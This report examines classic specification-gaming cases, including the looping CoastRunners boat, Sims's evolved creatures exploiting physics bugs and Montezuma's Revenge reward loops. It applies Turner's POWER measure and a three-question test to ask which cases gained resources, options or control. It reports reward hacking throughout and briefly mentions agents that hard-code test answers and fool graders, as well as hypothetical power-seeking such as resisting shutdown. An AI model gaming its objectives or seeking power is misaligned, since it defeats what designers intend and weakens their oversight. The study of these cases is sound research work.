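# Which classic specification-gaming examples involve gaining resources, options or control

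## What specification gaming is, and how to tell a gain in resources or control from a bug

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designers wanted. Researchers in artificial intelligence also call it reward hacking. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a short article from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Its main example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, a reasonable stand-in because a stacked block sits higher than one on the table. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

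Dozens of cases of specification gaming have been published, including a boat in a racing game that circled for points and never finished the course. Most are funny, but they also come up in a serious argument about where AI is heading. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. If that is right, a capable system with a faulty objective might go beyond exploiting the nearest loophole and engage in power-seeking, which means actively trying to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

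The Lego arm is not evidence that systems gain resources or control, since it ended up with only an upside-down block. Other entries on the same lists end with the system holding spare lives, or with an opponent that can no longer play. In AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who keeps the best-known list, finds the evidence for specification gaming strong and the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain. So it is worth checking what each system ended up with.

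The classic cases date from about 1983 to 2021, and nearly all involve programs that researchers trained or bred for a single task. Newer systems also game their specifications. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests of their work or attack the tests themselves, and that reason in writing about how to fool the grader. An evolved circuit or an Atari player cannot reason this way. The old examples are still worth studying because whatever those systems gained came from optimisation against a score, without ideas about power picked up from human text.

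The definition of specification gaming has no sharp boundary. A robot that drops the block has failed at the task without gaming anything. A program may also find a solution that nobody foresaw and everybody likes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts. They place the flipped block and move 37 on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference is whether the specification matched what the designers had in mind, which only the designers can settle.

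Krakovna and colleagues count exploiting a simulator bug as specification gaming, because they take the specification of a task to include the training environment as well as the reward. In one example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the physics made possible. This could be seen as a defect in the simulator alone, but the designers had wrongly assumed, probably without noticing, that simulated legs behave like real ones. Krakovna and colleagues also give a hypothetical example outside simulation, in which the designers of a system that optimises road traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and a clever enough system could find one. An exploit is therefore any way of scoring that uses a flaw in the objective, the simulator, the hardware or the judge.

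### How reinforcement learning and evolution select behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a numerical reward, which training pushes it to make as large as possible. One complete run of the task, from start to finish or time limit, is an episode. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Over many thousands of episodes, the training algorithm makes actions that tended to precede high reward more likely and other actions less likely. It uses only the reward, not a statement of the task's purpose. Training can also reinforce actions that earn nothing themselves but lead to later rewards. If picking up a key earns nothing but opening a door earns points, episodes that include the key will score better, so training strengthens the habit of picking up keys. An agent can therefore come to collect useful things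 without representing what they are useful for. Designers often add small rewards along the route to a distant goal, which is called reward shaping, and these extra rewards, like the boat's points, often cause trouble.

In evolutionary search, a program creates a population of candidates, such as robot controllers or whole simulated bodies, and scores each with a fitness function. It copies the best, introduces small random changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this to breeding horses for speed. For a legged robot, they suggest, the natural fitness function is the distance it walks before it falls. They also observe that a loophole in such a measure is often easier for evolution to find than the real solution, and they describe confusing the metric with the aim as mistaking the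 map for the territory. Some experiments have no fitness function. Digital organisms compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their code, and those that manage to copy themselves persist. Nobody wrote down an objective for these experiments, so the phrase "the literal objective" applies only loosely, and the number of surviving copies has to serve as the score.

Neither method checks how a score was achieved. If the fitness function measures only distance, a body that walks ten metres gets the same score as one that covers ten metres by toppling over.

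### Where the cases come from

For a long time these stories travelled by word of mouth. A researcher whose experiment had gone wrong would fix the bug, rerun it, and tell the tale at a conference. Lehman and colleagues set out to save this material. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of their field, received over 90 submissions, and cut them down to 27, which they published in March 2018 as a kind of greatest-hits album, with the contributors as co-authors. They sorted the 27 into four groups:

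- "selection gone wild", where the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter had in mind;
- unintended debugging, where evolution found and used an unknown fault in software or hardware;
- exceeded expectations, where the result was simply better than the experimenter had thought possible;
- convergence with biology, where digital evolution arrived at something that living nature had also produced.

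In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, only the anecdotes about wayward selection and unintended debugging are straightforwardly specification gaming. The rest are surprises, many of them welcome. The later journal version, from 2020, has 32 anecdotes and calls the wayward selection group "misspecified fitness functions", which explains a discrepancy readers may come across.

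Krakovna started her list in April 2018, a month after the first version of that article. She merged several existing collections, including those by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, into one public spreadsheet with 30 examples. Anyone could submit more through a form. Krakovna checked each candidate against the definition and kept those that were clearly hacks, leaving out solutions that were just poor or surprising. When the list had reached about 50 examples, she estimated that she had spent ten hours on it in total.

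By April 2020 the spreadsheet had around 60 entries. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, and AI Impacts gives the total as over 70, the highest figure published so far. Growth has been slow, and the 2024 copy contains no case later than 2021. Each entry has a title, a description ranging from a sentence to a short paragraph, the original authors and source, and a credit for whoever drew attention to it. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues, so adding the totals of the two catalogs would count those cases twice.

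A much larger collection went online in July 2026, with more than 3,000 reports of reward hacking by AI agents in everyday use, from minor annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. Because it covers people's experience with general-purpose agents rather than the laboratory and hobby experiments in the older catalogs, it shows how common reward hacking has become but adds few classic cases.

None of these is a statistical sample. Lehman and colleagues picked stories that had surprised the people who told them, Krakovna's contributors sent in hacks they found clear and memorable, and nobody recorded how many experiments ran without incident. Gains in resources may be underreported, because a creature that somersaults instead of walking is hard to miss, while an agent that quietly built up a reserve it wasn't supposed to have might look like a competent player. They may also be overrepresented,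 because Krakovna built her list as a resource for AI safety research, and readers with that interest would be quick to submit anything that resembled a power grab. It is not obvious which effect is larger. Any proportion calculated from the catalog is therefore weak evidence of how often trained systems behave in a given way.

### Three questions to put to each case

The catalogs sort their entries by what went wrong, if they sort them at all. The heading "Unintended debugging", for example, describes the cause of a behaviour but not what the system gained from it. The following test of three questions was written for this report and does not appear in the catalogs or in the theoretical work on power.

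1. Apart from a higher score, does the system now hold or control something, or can it reach something, that it could not before?
2. Does its later score depend on that gain?
3. Was the gain outside what the designers meant to allow?

A resource is something the system holds and can use later, such as lives, energy, objects or computing time. A push that disappears the instant it arises does not count, because the system cannot use it later. An option is an outcome the system can reach from its current state. Control is the ability to decide what an opponent, the environment or the judge can do. The score itself does not count as a resource, because every successful case of specification gaming would then involve a gain in resources by definition. An instrumental gain is a gain in resources, options or control that raises the score later and is not itself what the designers score.

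The flipped Lego block drops out immediately: the arm could do nothing afterwards that it could not do before.

An agent can also gain resources, options or control through ordinary good play. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent to complete the game. Staying alive is an instrumental gain, since the agent's later points depend on it, but it isn't specification gaming because the designers wanted the agent to stay alive. This is why the classification has to take into account what the designers wanted. Otherwise, a chess program that wins a rook would be in the same class as one that crashes its opponent's computer.

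All the answers are yes for the football entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, which comes from a 2019 simulated football environment. The agent faced a goalkeeper one-on-one and was supposed to beat the keeper with a shot. Instead, it kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to take the throw-in, which left the attacker a clear shot at goal. The agent could not get an undefended goal while the keeper stood in it, and the score that followed depended on the goal being undefended. The exercise was supposed to be about getting past a keeper.

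That story involves no bug, since throw-ins worked exactly as the rules of football say. The same list also describes a bug that brought no gain in resources or control. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned the program a perfect score but no resource or new option. Whether a behaviour exploited a bug therefore doesn't settle whether it brought a gain, and one case can have both, either or neither.

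Two of the questions can be hard to answer in practice. Saying that a system can reach something it "could not before" requires a comparison, and the sensible one is with the same system at the same point in the task, had it played as the designers expected. Designers' intentions are also sometimes vague. Carlsmith (2021) runs into the same problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He notes that AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its individual moves but did intend, at a higher level, for it to play well, and he deliberately leaves the notion of intended behaviour rough. Reasonable readers could disagree about some of the cases.

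The test doesn't cover whether the system planned anything. That question hardly makes sense for an evolved creature, and it is very difficult to answer from the outside for an Atari-playing system. Answering yes to all three questions is therefore a weaker finding than power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, which requires active efforts to gain or keep power. He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. That is harmful, but the system has not tried to gain or keep any power. It would be doing so if it hacked into more computers to work out its deliveries better, or resisted the people who wanted to take it off the grid. The three questions can identify a gain such as the extra computers, but not whether the system actively tried to get it.

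### Power as options, and a way to measure it

Carlsmith suggests that power of this kind can be thought of as the number of options an agent has, which connects "holds something useful" with "can reach something new". If an agent prefers some outcomes to others, then, other things equal, the more outcomes it can reach, the more likely it is that a good one is among them. Money, spare lives and a key all count as power on this view because each increases the number of outcomes the agent can reach. He adds that "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking", and he cites agents in a game of hide-and-seek as a rudimentary example of systems that discovered how to use resources.

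A bare count of options has an obvious weakness, since ten worthless options are no better than one. Turner and colleagues offer a measure that takes account of what the options might be worth. They work with a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and chooses among the actions available there. They then ask how well the agent could do from a given state if one did not know in advance which reward function it would have. Their measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

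POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state whose POWER one wants to know.
- R is a reward function, a list that assigns a number to every state, and R(s) is the reward for being in s itself.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much a delayed reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent.
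- V*(s) is the optimal value of s: the discounted sum of all rewards from s onwards, if the agent plays as well as anyone could.
- E is the average over many reward functions, which come from some probability distribution that the analyst chooses.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a sum over infinitely many future steps into roughly a reward per step. Without it, the values would grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

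For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and state s leads to a single outcome, where the agent stays forever. The agent receives that outcome's reward, r, at every step from the next one on, so V*(s) − R(s) is γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of s is 1/2, whatever the discount rate.

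If the agent can instead choose at s among three permanent outcomes, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, its best strategy is to go to the one with the largest reward and stay there. The same cancellation then leaves the largest of three random numbers. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the average of the largest is the area under the curve 1 − x³ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Each outcome is still worth 1/2 on average, as in the first calculation, so the improvement to 3/4 comes entirely from being able to choose.

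With n permanent outcomes available, an agent's POWER is n/(n + 1). Two outcomes give 2/3, a figure that Turner and colleagues also work out, and ten give 10/11. Each additional outcome adds less, with the second adding 1/6 and the tenth only 1/110. An agent that escapes from a dead end therefore gains far more than one that already has nine outcomes available and adds another.

POWER also depends on how well the agent can keep an outcome. In one state that Turner and colleagues analyse, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state from which it must return immediately, so it can occupy the neighbour at most every other step. Although a simple count gives two options, the state's POWER at γ = 0.9 is about 0.59, less than the 0.67 of a state with two outcomes that the agent can keep.

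The expectation E in the definition of POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this: if the distribution contains only the reward function "be in the dead end", the dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore compare states across distributions. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER under most distributions, because swapping the labels of the states turns a distribution that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. This is a reasonable sense of "more powerful", but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular reward function, and each system in the catalogs had one particular reward or fitness function.

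Calculating POWER by hand for a whole Atari game is impractical. The definition requires perfect play under every reward function in the distribution, and Turner and colleagues note that finding the best play for even one is hard. For the classic cases, the formula is a guide to what "more options" should mean, and the three questions are a rough manual substitute for calculating it. For example, a throw-in that leaves the goal empty makes new outcomes possible, but turning a block upside down does not.

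POWER is a property of states, so it doesn't explain why an agent went to one. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if, on average, it leads to states where POWER is at least as high. An agent that reached a roomy part of the maze by accident would meet that definition as well as one that planned to get there. Their theorems concern optimal policies, and they leave the extension to real, trained systems to future work.

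Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly complains that writers on the subject often slide from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he points out, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well. The classic systems had only a score to optimise, so the second claim follows more readily from the first for them than for a person, but it still does not follow automatically. An agent may be in a high-POWER state because training reinforced the gain for what it made possible later, or because the same move happened to earn immediate reward. To find out which, one has to check what the score rewarded at each step or, better, remove the later benefit and see whether the behaviour persists.

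## The boat that circled for points, and other scoring loops

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

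The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared a while after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, hitting each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

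Krakovna and colleagues later used the boat as an example of bad reward shaping, calling the points for targets a shaping reward. OpenAI describes the same loop, but in its account the points are the game's own score, which the researchers adopted as the reward. So the mistake was less in designing a bad incentive than in borrowing one that worked well enough for human players, who want to win the race anyway.

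### Why a loop can beat the finishing line

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a course takes 60 seconds and has 20 targets worth 10 points each, plus 100 points for finishing. A boat that hits every target and finishes earns 300 points in total. In the lagoon, three targets worth 10 points each reappear every 10 seconds, so a circling boat earns 3 points a second. It has 180 points when the racer finishes, draws level after 100 seconds, and has 900 points after five minutes, while the racer still has 300.

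The longer the boat can play, the bigger the prize for finishing must be for racing straight to the line to score more than circling. With a five-minute limit, the prize would have to rise from 100 points to more than 700. With an hour, it would have to exceed 10,600. If there is no time limit and future points count in full, no finite prize is large enough.

Time limits have a similar effect in real experiments. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) note that in some easy Atari games the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. They recommend dropping the usual cap on playing time and ending an episode only after five minutes without any reward (or, in practice, after 100 hours). An agent that keeps collecting rewards in a loop never triggers the five-minute rule. In the game Elevator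 Action, their agent learned to stay on the first floor and kill the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time. They say such loops are the optimal strategy in some games but definitely not the intended goal, and that a human would never play this way.

Researchers often clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable across games with very different scores, which makes large prizes even less effective. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes in Bowling and knock the pins down one by one. Ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1. Clipping would also cut a 10,000-point prize for finishing a race to 1.

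### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The problem is older than CoastRunners. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward when it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it circled the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point.

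Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which extra rewards are safe from this. Their solution is to attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of whatever the task itself pays. Here γ is the discount rate, as in the definition of POWER. The potential can be anything the designer likes, such as a rough estimate of how close a state is to the goal.

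When γ is 1, the shaping reward for a move is the difference in potential. Suppose the agent goes from state A to B to C and back to A. It collects Φ(B) − Φ(A), then Φ(C) − Φ(B), then Φ(A) − Φ(C). Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. The same is true of any loop, just as a hiker who returns to the car park has gone down exactly as far as up, whatever the route.

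With γ below 1, a single loop no longer sums to exactly zero, because later rewards count for less. But over an endless run the discounted shaping rewards still cancel in pairs, and what remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change that number by anything it does. The shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the shaping rewards is still best with them. (For γ = 1 the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, to which the designer gives a potential of zero.)

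Klassen (2016), in slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the difference with a bicycle on a line of four positions, with a goal worth 100 at the right-hand end. Each step loses 1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Enough round trips earn more than going to the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right, a step right still earns 2, but a step back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2, the same as without shaping.

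Points for targets that reappear do not have this form. To make them fit, the designer would have to take the points away again whenever a target came back. The reward for a soccer robot in the list *Specification Gaming Examples*, credited there to Ng and his co-authors, does not have this form either. The robot received a shaping reward for touching the ball, and it learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. If the reward had been based on a potential that was higher in contact with the ball, the robot would have lost as much each time it broke contact as it had gained from the touch.

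Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward of another form can make a worse policy look best. A designer who adds such a reward therefore has no general guarantee against this, though not every such reward produces a loop.

The theorem alone would not have fixed CoastRunners, though. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever objective the task already has, and OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing. If potential-based points had simply replaced the points for targets, every route would have been equally good, so the designers would also have needed to reward finishing. OpenAI suggested other remedies, such as training the agent to imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. Clark and Amodei also thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been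 enough to stop the circling.

### What the looping agents ended up with

After each circle, the boat is back where it started, waiting for the same three targets to reappear. OpenAI reports that it gained more points, but doesn't mention any extra boats, fuel or playing time that it could use later. The bicycle, the soccer robot and the Elevator Action agent also earn reward on each loop without becoming better equipped for the next.

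There is a reasonable argument that the boat does keep its options open by circling. If crossing the line ends the episode, a boat that finishes can do nothing more, while a boat in the lagoon can still go anywhere on the course, including to the finish. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, is therefore higher in the lagoon than past the finishing line. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related proof that, under most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward per step avoid immediate death in Pac-Man, even though most reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score. The boat could be avoiding the finish for the same reason.

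The invented course strengthens this objection. Racing there earns 5 points a second, while circling earns only 3. Circling still earns more over five minutes because the boat stops earning points once it finishes. If the boat could start another lap with all the targets restored, five laps would earn 1,500 points, against 900 for circling. An agent that circles on this course gives up points now to keep playing, as a player might pass up a bonus to stay alive.

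But if the course paid 150 points in all instead of 300, five laps would earn 750. Circling would then win even if finishing didn't end the episode. The boat would circle the same lagoon, but prolonging the episode would be a side effect of chasing the nearest points. OpenAI does not report how fast each strategy earned points or whether finishing ended the episode, so we can't tell from its account which version CoastRunners resembles.

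I lean towards the side effect, partly because of how Atari agents of that period handled a choice between points and playing time. In Riverraid, shooting a fuel container scores points at once, while picking it up lets the player continue for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the agents did not learn to treat fuel as useful and so died quickly. Since these agents missed a resource that the designers had put there for them to collect, I would be surprised if a similar agent avoided a finishing line to keep its options open, though one game is weak evidence.

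Even if the boat did stay in the lagoon to keep the episode going, it would only have kept options that it already had. Every boat has them at the start, and a boat racing normally has them until it finishes. Further circling adds almost nothing. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The lagoon is a longer loop, but the same reasoning applies, since whatever the boat can reach from one point on its circle it can reach from any other after a short delay. A loop that supplied spare lives, as one in the game Q*bert did, would increase the agent's resources.

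An option also has to be used before it can raise the score. On the original invented course, the best five-minute plan is to circle for four minutes and then race to the finish, which earns 720 + 300 = 1,020 points if the trip out of the lagoon takes no time. A boat that circles until the clock runs out keeps the option of finishing but earns no points from it.

Two loops in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge come closer to a gain in resources, options or control. The player explores rooms full of traps and collects items, including keys. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) documents a bug in one room of each level, where an agent that touches a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a delay, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the process indefinitely. Each round uses up the key, which is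 a resource, and leaves the agent stuck in the same level, with fewer new rooms ahead of it than an agent that had moved on.

The other loop is harder to classify. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a search program that saves promising positions in a game, returns to them and explores from there. The last room of each level contains treasure, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after some time. The program found a sequence of actions that prevents this, so the player can stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of 100 runs, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the next stage of training to keep them from inflating the scores.

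Without the bug, the search program could not have stayed in the treasure room, because the game's normal rules would have moved it on. Its later points depended on staying. On a strict reading, the answer to all three questions is yes. The program got rid of a rule that limited it, whereas the boat was always free to stay in its lagoon. Without that distinction, any repeatable trick could be described as an "option to repeat the trick", and the boat would pass too. I would call the program's gain in control borderline and narrow, because it gained only the ability to remain where the points are.

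The program could score higher by solving levels than by exploiting the bug. In another version, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the program information about which level it was on and made it prioritize positions in the highest level reached so far. Those runs spent less time exploiting the bug, and their highest scores came from routes that solved many levels.

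## Simulated creatures that drew energy from errors in the physics

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system that bred virtual creatures built from rectangular blocks. Their bodies and control networks evolved together. Each generation had about 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived to breed. The creatures that evolved included water snakes, paddlers with flippers, and crawlers that moved like inchworms.

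Sims guarded against the kind of circling seen in the racing boat and bicycle examples. He measured a swimmer's progress by its greatest distance from the starting point, so it had little to gain from circling. Creatures still found other unexpected ways to cheat, and Sims points to a reel of these bloopers on his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

Errors in the simulated physics let several of these creatures move without powering the movement themselves. Lehman and colleagues say the creatures got "free energy". Energy is a standard example of a resource, so if that description is accurate, these creatures gained a resource through a bug.

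### Falling, twitching and clapping

Some of the oddest ways of moving did not rely on a physics error. Sims first scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some of them adding a somersault. When a uniform pole 20 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre starts 10 metres up and lands 10 metres to the side. Over ten seconds that averages one metre per second with no moving parts, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much.

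The fall obeys the laws of physics. A raised weight releases energy as it falls, and the simulator supplied that energy by starting each creature upright. Before the scored run began, Sims removed the advantage by switching off friction and muscles and letting every body collapse until its centre of mass would sink no lower.

Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator and ran into the same problem twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as high. They had a long pole with a head made of a few large blocks, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

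The twitching swimmers, by contrast, did violate a physical law, the conservation of energy. A simulator advances in short time steps. The simplest way of doing this, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step, and Sims's simulator used it at first. The error is easiest to see with a weight of unit mass on a frictionless spring. Call its position x, its velocity v and the length of a time step h. The spring pulls the weight back with force ω²x, where ω (omega) is 2π times the number of swings per second. After one step, Euler's method gives

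x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy of the weight is E = ½v² + ½ω²x², which never changes on a real frictionless spring. With the new values put in, two terms cancel and the result is

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E.

Every step therefore adds spurious energy, and the fraction added grows with the square of the frequency. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second. One that swings ten times a second ends the second with about 51 times its starting energy. A creature's limb is not a frictionless spring, but the comparison suggests why quick twitches of small body parts sent Sims's swimmers through the water at unrealistic speeds when slower strokes did not.

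The jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

After Sims patched both faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that the laws of physics allow. The published version of the simulator uses a more accurate method than Euler's and uses an error estimate to shorten the time step when necessary. Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which covers later attempts to reproduce Sims's results on ordinary PCs, highlights deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines.

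### How a small body got a push from the floor

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, replaced the rigid blocks with up to 1,000 soft cells in a ten-by-ten-by-ten cube. Some cells acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, and others acted as soft or stiff support. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The article describes robots that walk, inch along or jump. The story of the faulty floor comes from Lehman and colleagues, who include all four people who built the robots.

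1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how finely it needed to divide time for each robot. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them short time steps. Bodies with few cells got long ones.
2. Evolution pared the robots down to a few cells, which put them on long time steps.
3. During a long step, the lowest cells could move far enough to end up below the floor before the simulator detected a collision.
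4. The simulator then corrected this impossible position by pushing the cells upwards.
5. The push set the robot vibrating, and the vibration carried it swiftly across the ground.

The push gives the robot energy that its muscles did not supply. Suppose the correcting force works like a spring, as it does in many physics engines. A ball that lands on a rubber mat slows down as it compresses the rubber, so the mat can return only the energy that the ball put in. A cell that jumps straight to a depth d below the floor has not slowed down, but it still receives the full push for that depth. That push supplies ½kd² of energy, where k is the stiffness of the spring. The depth is at most the cell's speed times the length of the time step, so a step ten times as long can yield up to a hundred times as much energy, which would explain why small robots had an advantage.

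To fix this, the researchers raised the minimum body size so that robots could no longer get long time steps by shrinking. They also changed how the time step was calculated to reduce sinking into the ground, and increased the damping on ground contact.

### When only the score was false

The vibrating robots did move in their simulated world, but in two other well-known cases the error produced only a good score.

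Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, evolved programs to control a brake that stops aircraft on a runway. Lehman and colleagues say the brake was on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums for every ten metres of cable. The program must stop the plane within 335 metres without damaging it or putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or 2.8 g on the pilot. Each failure adds penalty points, so a perfect program scores zero.

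Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected a long search but got nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs exploited the overflow that turned huge forces into zero. The stored number rolled over, like an odometer passing its highest reading, so the simulator recorded hardly any stress on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how a plane could stop if it met no force.

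The overflow only kept penalty points off the total. In Feldt's published experiment, braking was much harder. Feldt tested 80 programs on 10,000 landings each. The best failed 392 and the worst failed 3,609, which suggests that the simulator no longer had the fault. Feldt also stressed that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every program's score depends on it.

In the other case, William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms provided the score. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.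 This case also involves energy, but low energy was the score itself, so it can't count as a resource for improving the score.

### Whether free energy is a resource

Sims's twitching swimmers arguably gained a resource. He scored distance, not energy, but the distance depended on energy that the bug supplied by accident. The energy can last for a moment, since a jumper thrown into the air by the collision bug keeps its energy until it lands. A swimmer that can steer and goes twice as fast can reach eight times the volume of water in ten seconds. That could give it more POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, because many different goals would be easier to reach in the time available.

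The creature cannot store the energy it gains from errors in the physics. The energy goes straight into movement, and the resistance of the water soon uses it up, so a twitch early in the run cannot power a turn several seconds later.

The creatures weren't short of energy either, since neither Sims's creatures nor the soft robots had to eat or run on a battery. Sims limited each muscle's strength based on the thickness of the body parts it joined, but a creature could use that strength for the whole run without tiring. The bug let it move faster than its muscles allowed, so it gained speed but no additional resources.

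A different scoring rule would make the question harder. In one set of runs, Cheney and colleagues lowered a robot's score in proportion to its number of muscle cells, to imitate the effort of using muscles. A push from the floor could replace some of those cells and so reduce the deduction. Even then, the robot would have no reserve to draw on later.

Energy is clearly a resource in worlds where creatures can store it. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an evolution game whose programmer had to remove a survival strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. A creature that needs energy to survive can use the extra energy for whatever it does next, and so can digital organisms that compete for energy. The twitching swimmers, clapping jumpers and vibrating robots could not store energy, so their exploits brought no gain in resources, options or control, despite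 the phrase "free energy".

The creatures that fell over spent energy that their tall bodies already held. That energy was real, so they have a better claim to having a resource than the creatures that exploited physics errors. But they would have held just as much energy if they had tried to walk. Evolution did favour taller bodies, which start with more energy, but it also favours useful legs and flippers. If every useful body part counted as a gain in resources, every successful creature would be an example.

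Sims also held contests in which two creatures competed for control of a cube, and a tall creature could win by toppling onto it. To prevent this, Sims made taller creatures start further back and let their bodies settle before the contest. The score measured control of the cube, mainly by comparing how close each creature was to it at the end, so control was the goal of the contest and not a means to anything further.

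### Through walls and past fireballs

Errors in simulated worlds can let creatures get past barriers as well as move faster. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, robots evolve while the player watches, and players put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial Torque game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

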